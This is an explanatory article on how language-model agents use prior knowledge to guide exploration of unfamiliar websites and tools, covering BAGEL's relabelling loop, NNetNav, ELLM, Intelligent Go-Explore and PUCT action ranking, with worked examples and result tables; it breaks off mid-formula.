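# Using a language model's prior knowledge to guide exploration of unfamiliar software and discover uses of tools

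## Why would an agent need prior knowledge to explore unfamiliar software?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model operates other software. The model reads a description of the screen, chooses a click or keystroke, reads the result and chooses again. Such agents book flights, answer email and query databases, often on websites the model did not see in training, and small details of an unfamiliar interface can stop them. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a box that asks for a date. The agent can type the date on some sites but has to pick it from a pop-up calendar on others, and without detailed knowledge of the site, the model cannot know which until it tries. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with airports, where one site accepts a typed code and another requires a choice from a menu.

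People can show an agent how each website works, but they can't record every possible use of every site. An agent that explores on its own doesn't need these demonstrations, but it has to choose what to try, because most programs allow far more combinations of clicks than it could test. Researchers have therefore used the general knowledge of language models to guide the choice. A language model's training text covers many web forms, inboxes and online shops, so an agent can use the model's knowledge to judge which actions are worth trying in a new program and what a sequence of actions might be useful for.

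### Basic terms

The software that an agent operates is its environment. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at one moment, such as the text and structure of a web page. An action is one thing the agent can do in reply, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. A trajectory is the record of a whole run, with observations *o* and actions *a* in order:

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T, o_T+1)

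A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action. When the agent has an instruction *g*, the policy is written π(a | τ, g), the probability of each action *a* given the trajectory so far, τ, and the instruction. For the agents discussed here, the policy is usually a prompted language model. The prompt lists the available actions, the history and the instruction. The model writes its choice as text, and a small controller program turns that text into a real click or command. Without an instruction, the policy becomes π(a | τ), an exploration policy, and acting on it is undirected exploration.

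The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model. The model uses a tool by writing a function call with the necessary arguments. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) divides a tool into a name, documentation, an optional list of parameters and the executable function. The model reads the first three, but the result depends on the function, which may not behave as they describe.

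Calling a tool is an action, and the tool's output is the next observation. A *use* of tools is often a chain of such calls. In one example from *BAGEL*, the task is to find researchers linked to both of two named authors, and no single tool can do this. An agent can load a graph of authors, list the neighbours of each named author, and run a line of Python to keep the names on both lists. An agent that learns it can combine the tools this way has discovered something about the environment, much as it does when it finds the calendar behind the date box.

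A language model's prior is its estimate, learned in training, of which actions, tasks and tool uses are likely or useful in an environment before it has seen that environment. The term comes from statistics, where a prior is a belief held before looking at the evidence. A model with a good prior about email predicts that clicking "Forward" will bring up a box for the recipient, even in an unfamiliar email program.

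### How large the search is

Suppose a program offers 20 possible actions at every step, and a useful task takes eight steps. The number of different eight-step sequences is

20⁸ = 25,600,000,000.

At one action per second, an agent would need about 6,500 years to run every sequence. If exactly one sequence completed the task, an agent choosing uniformly at random would need 25.6 billion attempts on average. If a thousand sequences did, it would still need 25.6 million.

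Both 20 and eight are realistic figures. Screens in AITW, a dataset of recorded phone use, typically hold between 10 and 100 elements, according to *Less is More* (2025). Mind2Web contains over 2,000 tasks from more than 100 real websites. *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024) reports that these tasks take 7.3 actions on average, on pages with over 1,000 elements. Many of those elements are text or layout that don't respond to clicks. Still, only a tiny part of a page matters to any one task. *Region4Web* (2026) reports a median of six actions on a page with thousands of elements.

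Typing enlarges the search further, because a text box accepts any string. The text adventure game Zork I recognises 697 words and takes commands of up to five words. *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021) calculates that this gives 697⁵, or about 1.64 × 10¹⁴, possible commands at every step, compared with on the order of a hundred moves in chess or Go.

Very few of these sequences do anything that a user would want. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of forwarding an email, which takes four steps: click the email's title, click "Forward", type an address, and click "Send". If 20 actions are available at each step, there are 160,000 four-step sequences, and a single mistake can spoil an otherwise correct one. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns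 from a numerical reward. In the web tasks it covers, the reward arrives only at the end and is high for only a small fraction of attempts. A program that tries actions blindly gets the same failing score nearly every time, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

The raw count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because many sequences are equivalent. Filling in a name and then an address produces the same form as filling them in the reverse order, and clicking on a blank area changes nothing. An agent that recognises screens it has already visited can skip much of this repetition.

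If general knowledge instead reduces the 20 actions to three plausible ones at each step, 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences remain, and the agent could run them all in under 15 hours at the same pace.

### Three meanings of "random" exploration

Researchers use "random" or "undirected" for at least three procedures that have little in common.

The simplest way to explore without prior knowledge is to click uniformly at random. Monkey, a testing program in Android's developer kit, does something close to this. Android's official documentation describes its output as a pseudo-random stream of clicks, touches and gestures. *Humanoid* (2019) explains that these go to random places on the screen, regardless of the interface's structure. *Improving Mobile User Interface Testing with Model Driven Monkey Search* (Doyle, Saber and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them do nothing within the app. A more efficient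 version chooses only from the elements that accept input, but it is still as likely to choose "Send" as "Help".

Systematic traversal replaces chance with a fixed rule. In a depth-first search, the program takes an untried control on the current screen, continues from wherever that leads, and backs up when it runs out of untried controls. *PADRAIG* (Doyle, Laurent and Ventresque, 2026) uses such a search to help map an Android app before generating tests for it. The search requires no information about what the app is for, and because the program keeps a record, it repeats itself less than a random clicker does. But a traversal rule doesn't determine what to type into a text box (the tests *PADRAIG* generates consist only of taps), and it gives every entry in a list of countries the same priority as the checkout button. The resulting map shows the app's screens but not what a person might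 want to do on them.

Sampling a language model without a task can be confused with random exploration. *BAGEL* refers to "randomly explored trajectories", but the actions in them were chosen by a language model that was prompted for "diverse and interesting tasks (that a human might give to an agent)". In *NNetNav*, the prompt also describes a plausible user of the site, to make the runs more varied. This exploration is undirected in the sense defined above, since nobody has assigned the model a task. It is not random in the way that Monkey is, because the model's prior knowledge influences every step.

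Removing the hint about human tasks from the prompt would not make the choices uniform. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents given no external task still behaved consistently across models and runs. Models also tend to fail when asked directly for a random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". The models favoured "up", but when the researchers listed the same words in a different order, they favoured "left" and "right".

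Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before it draws each word, is the usual way to get more variety, and Murty and colleagues mention it for *BAGEL*'s exploration policy. But it does little when the model strongly prefers one option. If the model's internal scores for two options differ by Δ, the odds between them at temperature *T* are e^(Δ/T) to 1. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 in some of their tests. With a gap of 14, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1 at a temperature of 2, the highest the model's interface allows, and a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17.

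A language model's choices during undirected exploration therefore reflect both its knowledge of software and unrelated habits, such as favoring items at a certain position in a list. If a paper compares its method with "random exploration" by a language model without a task, it is comparing two ways of using prior knowledge. The comparison does not measure how much the prior knowledge itself helps.

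### Exploration against exploitation

An agent that learns by acting has to divide its steps between exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best given what it knows, and exploration, which is taking an action to find out what that action does. Exploring uses up a step that could have gone to something reliable, but an agent that never explores can't find anything better than what it already knows. It also has to exploit at some point to put its findings to use. At the date box, the agent could exploit by typing the date, since typing usually works, or explore by first clicking on the box to see whether a calendar opens.

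In classical reinforcement learning, an agent's knowledge typically comes from its own earlier attempts in the same environment, so it has little to exploit at first. A language model starts with expectations formed elsewhere and can act on them from the first step. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the term premature exploitation for acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. The agent may confidently follow a badly informed plan or misjudge what arguments a tool takes, and the errors then accumulate. They propose that the agent first explore for a fixed number of steps without a task, then summarise what it found and use the summary when a task arrives.

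Prior knowledge also narrows the actions an agent tries, which shrinks the search but can exclude useful actions. *What can you do with a rock?* (2017), a paper on text adventure games, describes a tradeoff in which the agent needs enough actions to handle any situation it meets, yet every added action enlarges the search. The paper's goal is an agent that tries only actions that "make sense". Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, pursued a similar goal with a language model trained on records of people playing such games. The model proposes a short list of commands, and a reinforcement-learning agent ranks them. The agent cannot pick a command that is missing from the list, however useful it would have been.

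In the earlier example, if one of the eight steps needs an action outside the three plausible ones, none of the 6,561 sequences completes the task. A prior that makes the right action unlikely, without excluding it, does less damage. Suppose the model gives the right action a probability of one half at each step, so that a run succeeds one time in 256. If that probability drops to one in a thousand at a single step, a run succeeds one time in 128,000. This is still 200,000 times better than choosing uniformly at random throughout the task, but at the unusual step, random choice would succeed one time in 20, which is 50 times better than the model. The prior is therefore less useful for a program's unusual features than for its conventional ones.

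A model relying on prior knowledge can also propose tasks that can't be done. In *NNetNav*, Murty and colleagues distinguish plausible instructions from feasible ones. For example, deleting the first post in a Reddit forum is a plausible request, but not always possible. General knowledge can't supply names from deep inside a site either, so a model that has seen only the front page of a code-hosting service must explore further before it can propose a task about a particular person's contributions to a particular project.

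How much prior knowledge helps depends on how researchers use it. A recording of aimless clicks is of little use until someone, or another model, works out what task the clicks might have accomplished. The same knowledge can be used at other points, for instance to decide which screens to revisit, but the agent has to rely on experiment instead when a tool's documentation is missing or wrong. Judging how well any of this works requires a way to score exploration and a fair comparison with random and systematic search, including cases where the prior knowledge misleads the agent. An agent that presses buttons to learn what they do may also send, buy or delete something, or discover a capability that the software's makers never meant to provide.

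## How can aimless exploration be turned into examples of useful tasks?

Aimless exploration produces trajectories without instructions, and relabelling adds the instructions afterwards. Suppose an agent exploring an inbox opens a message from Darcy, clicks "Forward", types "Dionis" and clicks "Send". A person or a language model can read the trajectory and label it "Forward Darcy's email to Dionis". Together, the instruction and trajectory form a demonstration that a later agent can copy.

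Murty and colleagues proposed using a language model's own knowledge of software to make such demonstrations in BAGEL (Bootstrapping Agents by Guiding Exploration with Language), presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2024. They described the method as "using LM priors to shape random exploration". All their results come from PaLM-2, a Google model now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

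Other researchers had already relabelled the behaviour of agents with a physical or simulated body. Murty and colleagues explain that those agents could get around their environment and needed labels only to connect their behaviour with language. A language model using software has the opposite problem. Web pages are largely text, so it can easily match the word "forward" in an instruction to a button marked "Forward", but, as with the date box, it has to try an unfamiliar page to learn how the page reacts.

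### Hindsight relabelling

Relabelling comes from reinforcement learning, where it helps algorithms learn from failed attempts. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is also a correct example of how to hit the spot where the puck went.

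Andrychowicz and colleagues stored each of an agent's failed runs twice, once with its original target and once with the state it had ended in as the target. They tested this on a puzzle with a row of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the agent receives a penalty at each step until the row matches a random target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible settings, so an untrained agent will almost never see anything except the penalty. A standard learning algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without the second copy, and rows of up to 50 with it.

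*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes this as the most common form of goal relabelling and lists two assumptions behind it. Success must be binary, and there must be a function that returns the goal each state achieves. In the puzzle, the function reads off the row, so the new label is always correct.

Instructions in English don't come with a function like that. An inbox may look the same whether an agent sent a reply or opened the reply box and cancelled. According to Murty and colleagues, earlier attempts to extend hindsight relabelling to language typically captioned only the last observation. BAGEL's labeller reads the whole trajectory. Its labels can still be wrong, so BAGEL runs each doubtful label again as an instruction and has a judge model check the result. Hindsight experience replay trains a policy on the relabelled runs, whereas BAGEL puts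 the finished demonstrations into the model's prompt without changing its weights.

### The components of BAGEL

BAGEL has five components, and the same PaLM-2 model performs all of them with different prompts.

The exploration policy, π_explore(a | τ), produces the undirected runs. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then an action, following the ReAct prompt format. A run ends when the model outputs "Finish" or has taken 15 actions.

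The labeller, p_label(g | τ), writes an instruction *g* for a finished trajectory τ. On web tasks, its prompt contains the first page, the last page, the list of actions and a summary of what each action changed. The prompt describes the run as the work of an agent following a precise instruction, which the labeller must guess. It also requires that every action contribute to the result. Neither is true of an aimless run, so the labeller has to find the task that best explains it.

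The instruction-following agent, p_agent(τ | g), carries out a given instruction in the real environment, which produces a new trajectory.

The filter, s(g, τ), uses a judge model to check whether the trajectory fulfils the instruction. The judge's prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5, with 5 reserved for a task done perfectly, and BAGEL converts the score to 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. On web tasks, BAGEL shows the judge only the first and last pages, so a run that reaches the right page through several pointless clicks can still pass.

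A run can also start with the instruction generator, p_instruct(g), which generates a task from the landing page and the list of possible actions before the agent has done anything. On tool-use tasks, it uses only the list of tools. Murty and colleagues call a run that begins this way instruction-first, and one that begins with the exploration policy trajectory-first.

### The round trip

In the trajectory-first version, the components work together as follows:

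1. The exploration policy produces a first trajectory, τ⁰.
2. The labeller writes an instruction for the current trajectory: gᵗ ~ p_label(· | τᵗ).
3. The filter checks the pair. If it accepts, BAGEL stores the pair as a demonstration and stops.
4. If it rejects, the agent carries out the label as an instruction, τᵗ⁺¹ ~ p_agent(· | gᵗ), and the process returns to step 2.

The symbol ~ means that the model draws one answer at random from its probabilities. BAGEL allows up to five rounds and discards the attempt if the filter never accepts a result. The instruction-first version starts at step 4 with an invented task.

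Murty's doctoral thesis, *Building the Learning-from-Interaction Pipeline for Large Language Models* (2025), traces one case on a page where the user must pick a date from a calendar and submit it.

| Trajectory | Label | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open calendar, Next, Prev, Next, Prev, Prev, finish | Change month from December to October | Rejects |
| Open calendar, Next, Prev, Prev, 7th, finish | Change month to October 7th and submit | Rejects |
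| Open calendar, Prev, Prev, 7th, Submit | Change month to October 7th and submit | Accepts |

The label in the middle row is wrong, because the agent never clicked "Submit", but it is still a good instruction. When the agent carried it out, it clicked "Submit" and skipped the needless click on "Next". Ordinary relabelling only changes the instruction to fit the trajectory. The round trip can also change the trajectory, so a mistaken label can still lead to a correct demonstration.

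Some later methods keep parts of this design. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) takes runs that failed at an assigned task, has a model write a new task that fits what the agent did, and runs the agent again on that task. About half of the failed runs become successes. *AgentHER* (2026) also relabels failed runs, but has a different company's model check the labels and instructs it not to defer to the model that wrote them. In BAGEL, the same model writes and checks the labels, so it may accept a label based on its own misreading of a run.

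### What repeated round trips do

Each round changes which trajectories are likely. Let p_k(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ after *k* rounds. Murty and colleagues give the update as

p_k(τ) = Σ_{τ′, g′} p_{k−1}(τ′) · p_label(g′ | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g′).

The sum runs over every earlier trajectory τ′ and every label g′. Each term multiplies the probabilities that the previous round produced τ′, that the labeller described it as g′, and that the agent, told to do g′, produced τ. A trajectory becomes more likely if the agent produces it when following the sort of instruction the labeller tends to write. The agent acts in the real environment, so no trajectory can complete an instruction that the software doesn't support.

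Some invented numbers show how the update behaves. A trajectory is meaningful if it accomplishes something a user might want, and meaningless otherwise. Suppose 20% of the first trajectories are meaningful. The labeller writes a real task for 90% of the meaningful trajectories and 50% of the meaningless ones, and a vague one, such as "Use the calendar", for the rest. The agent produces a meaningful trajectory from 80% of real tasks and 20% of vague ones.

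A meaningful trajectory then leads to another meaningful one with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and a meaningless trajectory leads to a meaningful one with probability

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If *m* is the meaningful share in one round, the share in the next is

0.74*m* + 0.50(1 − *m*) = 0.50 + 0.24*m*.

The share rises from 0.20 to 0.548, 0.632, and then 0.652, approaching 0.50 / 0.76 ≈ 0.658. Each round closes 76% of the remaining gap, so most of the improvement comes in the first round.

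The limit does not depend on the starting share. If 90% of the first trajectories had been meaningful, the share would have fallen to 0.716, 0.672 and then 0.661, toward the same limit. Better components would change the limit. For example, an agent that succeeded on 95% of real tasks instead of 80% would raise it to about 0.82.

The update leaves out the filter, which stops the loop for every pair it accepts. Suppose 200 of the first 1,000 trajectories are meaningful, and the filter accepts 90% of meaningful trajectories and 20% of meaningless ones. It stores 180 meaningful and 160 meaningless trajectories, so 53% of the collection is meaningful. The other 660 go through another round, and about 335 of them come back meaningful. The filter now stores 301 meaningful trajectories and 65 meaningless ones, so 82% of the new additions are meaningful. The share rises because more of the trajectories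 reaching the filter are meaningful. But the 160 meaningless trajectories from the first round stay in the collection, because BAGEL does not revisit a pair it has accepted.

Repeatedly using a model's answers to generate new questions can reveal its prior beliefs. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age below the answer, asked again, and continued for 12 rounds. In theory, if every answer follows Bayes' rule with the same prior, the distribution of answers converges to that prior, whatever the first question was. GPT-4's answers settled after about two rounds for male lifespan and about 11 for film earnings.

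BAGEL doesn't satisfy the conditions of that theory, because its trajectories come from a real program and its labeller and agent need not be consistent with each other. Still, the resemblance suggests that round trips pull demonstrations towards tasks the model was already likely to generate. In the extreme case, if the labeller wrote familiar tasks regardless of the trajectory, the result would be the same as inventing instructions without exploring.

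Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found a similar drift when they passed texts along chains of language models. Biases too small to notice in one output can build up and pull the text towards particular states. The effect is stronger for some properties, such as toxicity, than for others, such as length. BAGEL gives such drift less opportunity to build up because it runs at most five rounds and stops at the first accepted pair.

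### Results on web pages and tool questions

Murty and colleagues tested BAGEL on two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ is a collection of small artificial web pages, each with one kind of task, such as booking a flight or replying to an email. They used the ten hardest of the 55 tasks from earlier work, running each 50 times with different details. Without demonstrations, the agent averaged below 0.95 out of 1 on each of the ten. ToolQA contains questions from eight domains that an agent has to answer by combining tools, including databases, a calculator, a document search tool and a Python interpreter. Its score, F1, measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

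BAGEL started from 60 trajectories or invented instructions for MiniWoB++ and 200 for ToolQA. When a test instruction arrived, a retrieval program found the three demonstrations with the most similar instructions and placed them in the agent's prompt. No person had shown the agent how to do anything. The thesis by Murty contains the full results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | MiniWoB++ | ToolQA |
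|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 46.8 | 40.9 |
| Instruction-first, no round trips | 52.0 | 38.8 |
| Instruction-first, up to five rounds | 56.0 | 43.3 |
| Trajectory-first, no round trips | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| Trajectory-first, up to five rounds | 61.0 | 42.2 |

The best version gained 14.2 points on MiniWoB++ and 2.4 on ToolQA. Each MiniWoB++ average covers 500 attempts, so chance would typically move it by about two points, which is too little to explain the 14.2-point gain. But the size of that gain depends on the choice of 10 hard tasks. If scores on the other 45 tasks stayed the same, the average over all 55 would rise by only about 2.6 points.

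The versions without round trips still used the filter, so the table shows the effect of repetition separately from the effect of discarding bad pairs. On MiniWoB++, labelling and filtering the first trajectories added 6.2 points, and the round trips added eight more. On ToolQA, the whole gain came from the round trips. Labelling and filtering alone added nothing there, and they lowered the score by about two points in the instruction-first version.

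On MiniWoB++, starting with a trajectory scored five points higher than starting with an instruction. Murty and colleagues suggest that the instructions PaLM-2 was likely to propose did not match those used on these artificial pages. On ToolQA, starting with an instruction scored 1.1 points higher, possibly because the tool list already describes each tool, so the model can propose a sensible question without trying any of them. However, this gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

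The gains varied by task. Scores rose by about 20 points on choosing a date, playing tic-tac-toe and using a search box with autocomplete. All three tasks depend on how the page reacts to the agent's actions.

Demonstrations in a prompt can help without teaching the model how to do the tasks they show. They might only remind it what a valid action looks like. Murty and colleagues tested this on ToolQA with two controls. When they replaced the retrieved demonstrations with random ones, the score fell to 38.0, below the 40.9 of the agent with no demonstrations. When they kept the retrieved demonstrations but paired each instruction with the trajectory for a different one, the score was 41.4. Correctly paired demonstrations scored 42.2. Correct pairing therefore added 0.8 points, which is slight evidence that the agent learned how to carry out particular tasks.

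BAGEL's demonstrations reduced execution failures, which are actions that the environment rejects, such as typing into a checkbox or calling a tool with the wrong syntax. After a failure, the agent reads the error message and tries again, up to five times. With the demonstrations, the average number of failures fell from 1.3 to 0.1 on the date task, from 3.0 to 0.6 on booking a flight, and from 3.0 to 1.9 on ToolQA. The agent had learned which actions these environments accept, and each failure it avoided saved a call to the model.

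None of these comparisons includes an agent that clicked uniformly at random, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from letting a language model choose the first clicks.

### Wrong and one-sided demonstrations

The filter accepted many wrong demonstrations. When Murty and colleagues ran the MiniWoB++ demonstrations themselves and removed those that did not carry out their instructions, the average over the ten tasks rose by another 7 points, about half as much as BAGEL had already gained.

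Some mistakes are hard to see even on a careful reading. One published demonstration for ToolQA is labeled "What are David's plans this weekend?" The agent searches David's calendar and answers with an event on the evening of September 16th, 2022. No step in the trajectory establishes which weekend the question refers to, although the question and answer look like a natural pair.

Removing errors doesn't make the examples more varied. Murty and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by what they accomplished and found that they clustered around a few tasks. On the email page, the most common demonstration was starring a message, and on ToolQA it was a question that the graph tool could answer alone. Rarer uses also appeared, including replying to an email and combining the graph tool with Python.

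On the flight-booking page, every demonstration booked a flight in December, although the test dates were spread more evenly over the year. A filter that examines one demonstration at a time can't detect this imbalance, because each December booking may be correct. The cause might simply be a calendar that opens on December, like the one in the date task. Murty and colleagues expect more varied starting trajectories to help on all the tasks.

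Flight booking was also the longest task, at between 8 and 20 actions, and BAGEL stopped every run at 15. The demonstrations raised the agent's score on this task from 5% to 15%. Murty and colleagues think further progress would need better planning over long sequences of actions, for example by dividing a task into parts.

On SciRex, the part of ToolQA about machine-learning papers, no version of the agent answered any questions correctly, with or without demonstrations. BAGEL had used PaLM-2 to explore the paper search tool and produce questions such as "What are the different approaches for computing graph similarity?", which a general paragraph can answer. The test questions required specific numbers from particular papers. PaLM-2's questions were reasonable for a user to ask, but they gave the agent no practice at finding such numbers.

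Similarly, the score rose by only 5 points on a page that imitates a search engine. BAGEL's demonstrations included searching for cats and going to the third page of results, but in the test the agent had to open, say, the ninth result, which required keeping track of how many results each page shows. Murty and colleagues suggest giving the method a little information about what users will ask, though this would make it less independent of people.

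BAGEL's collection was also small. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists it at 260 items, the sum of the 60 and 200 starting points. Insta, a later project in the same table, has 150,000 tasks, also derived from trajectories. In the thesis, Murty calls BAGEL an "early attempt" and notes that it ran mainly on the simple pages of MiniWoB++. A real website has a far larger search space, so labelling runs only after they end wastes most of the effort. BAGEL's successor, NNetNav, therefore has the model label a run every few steps and abandons the run if the model can't yet name anything it has done.

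## Where else in exploration can a language model's knowledge be used?

BAGEL uses a language model's knowledge to choose actions and to label finished runs. Researchers have also used it to decide which goals to reward, when to abandon a run, which earlier state to return to, what to click next and what to practise. A mistake does more harm at some of these points than at others. A poorly chosen click wastes one step, but if a model never proposes a certain goal, the agent may never learn the skill that goal requires.

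### Proposing goals

A reinforcement-learning agent that explores without a task has no reward to learn from. A common substitute is to reward novelty, meaning situations the agent has not seen before or cannot predict. But much novelty is useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of leaves moving on a tree, which are endlessly novel. Its method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), rewards the agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests.

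In ELLM, the language model never acts. A separate, much smaller neural network plays a game and learns from the rewards. At each step:

1. A captioning program describes the scene in words, for example that the player can see water, grass and a cow.
2. The language model reads the description and a list of permitted verbs, and suggests goals such as "drink water" and "attack cow". ELLM deletes any goal that the agent has already reached in that episode.
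3. The agent acts, and another captioning program describes what it did.
4. An encoder, E, converts the caption *c* and the suggested goals g₁, …, g_k into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. ELLM compares them by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

The best match becomes the reward if it is above a threshold *T*:

r = maxᵢ cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if this is greater than *T*, and 0 otherwise.

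An agent that attacks the cow would match "attack cow" exactly and receive a reward of 1. Attacking it again in the same episode would earn nothing.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM on Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They replaced its all-purpose "do" command with verb-noun combinations, which gave the agent 260 possible actions, many of them absurd. ELLM's agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. An oracle agent, given the sensible goals, unlocked nine, and agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three. One of the novelty agents had the same exact reward detector as the oracle but was also rewarded for nonsense such as drinking a tree, so most of the gap between three and nine comes from knowing which goals make sense. ELLM's language model, an early OpenAI system called Codex, closed about half of that gap.

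About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Many of the bad ones, such as building a house, did no harm because they were impossible in the game, so the agent could never earn a reward for them. Omissions were more serious. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the agent had no incentive to learn how.

ELLM also needs a description of every state and action in words. In Crafter, these descriptions came from the game's internal data. When Du and colleagues used a trained captioning model to describe actions instead, its captions sometimes included achievements that hadn't happened, and performance fell somewhat.

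### Stopping bad runs

NNetNav checks a run while it is in progress, because Murty and colleagues assume that any complex task consists of smaller tasks that a person could also describe. For example, buying a gift might start with searching for a mug.

NNetNav works as follows:

1. A language model acts on the site in the role of an invented user. After each action, it writes a short summary of what changed on the page.
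2. After every four actions, up to 40, the model reads the summaries and writes an instruction that the run so far could have been following.
3. A judge model decides whether the changes fit the instruction. If they don't, NNetNav drops the run and starts another.
4. If they do, NNetNav stores the instruction and the run so far as a demonstration, and the run continues.

One long run can therefore produce several demonstrations, each containing the one before. The original actions may include detours, so the model goes back through each demonstration and writes the action it would have taken at each step if it had known the instruction.

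In a smaller trial on WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, NNetNav had dropped over 60% of runs by the sixteenth action. If each check dropped the same share of the remaining runs, about 21%, the average run would last

4 × (1 + 0.79 + 0.79² + … + 0.79⁹) ≈ 17 actions

instead of 40. Some of this saving would go towards the extra calls to the labeller and judge. On the simple pages of MiniWoB++, 65% of runs ended at the first check, usually because the agent had attempted actions that the page rejected.

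For the main experiment, Murty and colleagues ran NNetNav with Llama-3.1-70B on 20 websites, 15 of them live, and collected 10,272 demonstrations. About a tenth of these had more than 20 actions. They then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena's 812 tasks, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and GitHub. GPT-4 without extra training scored 14.1% and 33.5%.

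These scores are far below what agents have since achieved on similar tests. Even in Murty and colleagues' comparison, a system that used human supervision reached 50.0% on WebArena. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *OSExpert* that Agent-S3 reportedly achieved near-human performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

The small model improved partly by copying a larger one, and training on any collection of the larger model's runs might have produced that part of the gain. Murty and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o mini as the larger model. On WebArena, training on NNetNav's demonstrations raised the small model's score to 7.2%, while the same number of instruction-first demonstrations raised it to 4.2%. On eight MiniWoB++ tasks, NNetNav's demonstrations raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.48, while the instruction-first ones didn't help.

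Much of what the small model learned was specific to the sites NNetNav explored. The model scored 16.3% on WebArena when trained only on WebArena's own sites, but 9.5% when trained only on the live sites.

### Choosing where to return

When NNetNav abandons a run, it loses any useful state the run had reached. An earlier algorithm, Go-Explore, avoids this by keeping an archive of states, returning to a promising one and exploring from there. It became known for solving Atari games with very rare rewards, but its designers had to write rules for each game about which states were worth keeping. In one game, the rules used the number of keys the player was carrying.

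Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, replaced these rules with questions to GPT-4. Their version repeats three stages:

1. **Select.** GPT-4 sees a numbered list of the saved states and picks the most promising.
2. **Explore.** The program restores that state, and GPT-4 chooses a short series of actions. Its prompt lists the actions it has already tried from there.
3. **Update.** GPT-4 decides whether each new state is "interestingly new" and should join the archive. In larger environments, the program first adds every state and then asks GPT-4 which ones to remove.

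Lu and colleagues tested this on puzzles and games. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The method solved all 100 puzzles within 150 operations each and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search. In BabyAI, an agent moves through a grid of rooms and sees only part of it. On the hardest task, putting one object next to another, the method succeeded in 84% of attempts, 36 points more than the next best. It also led by 36 points in a text game about cooking. In a text maze with a hidden coin, it was the only method that found the coin. GPT-4 favoured rooms with unexplored exits and discarded rooms whose exits it had used up, much as a breadth-first search would.

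The researchers then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of saved state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| No list of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
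| All choices random, archive keeps every state | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Original Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most. Its choice of where to return clearly mattered in BabyAI, where choosing at random instead reduced successes from 21 of 25 attempts to 12. In the cooking game, successes fell from 23 to 19, which could be chance.

In the Game of 24, removing the list of tried actions hurt performance more than choosing actions at random did. Without the list, GPT-4 presumably kept returning to the same few actions, which random choice wouldn't do.

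The method assumes that the program can restore any saved state exactly. This is easy in a game simulator, but a website may not allow it. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead return to a state by replaying the recorded actions that led to it, although this fails if an earlier action has permanently changed something.

### Ranking actions

A list of tried actions is a simple way to correct a prior with experience. A more flexible way is to give each action a score that depends on both. Solodko and Wagle (2026), in *SCREENSEARCH*, do this with PUCT, a formula from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. On screen *s*, their system takes the action *a* with the highest value of

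Q(s, a) + P(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average reward from earlier uses of action a on screen s. P(a | s) is the prior probability that the action is worth trying on that screen. N(s) is the total number of actions taken on the screen so far, and N(s, a) is the number of times action a has been used there.

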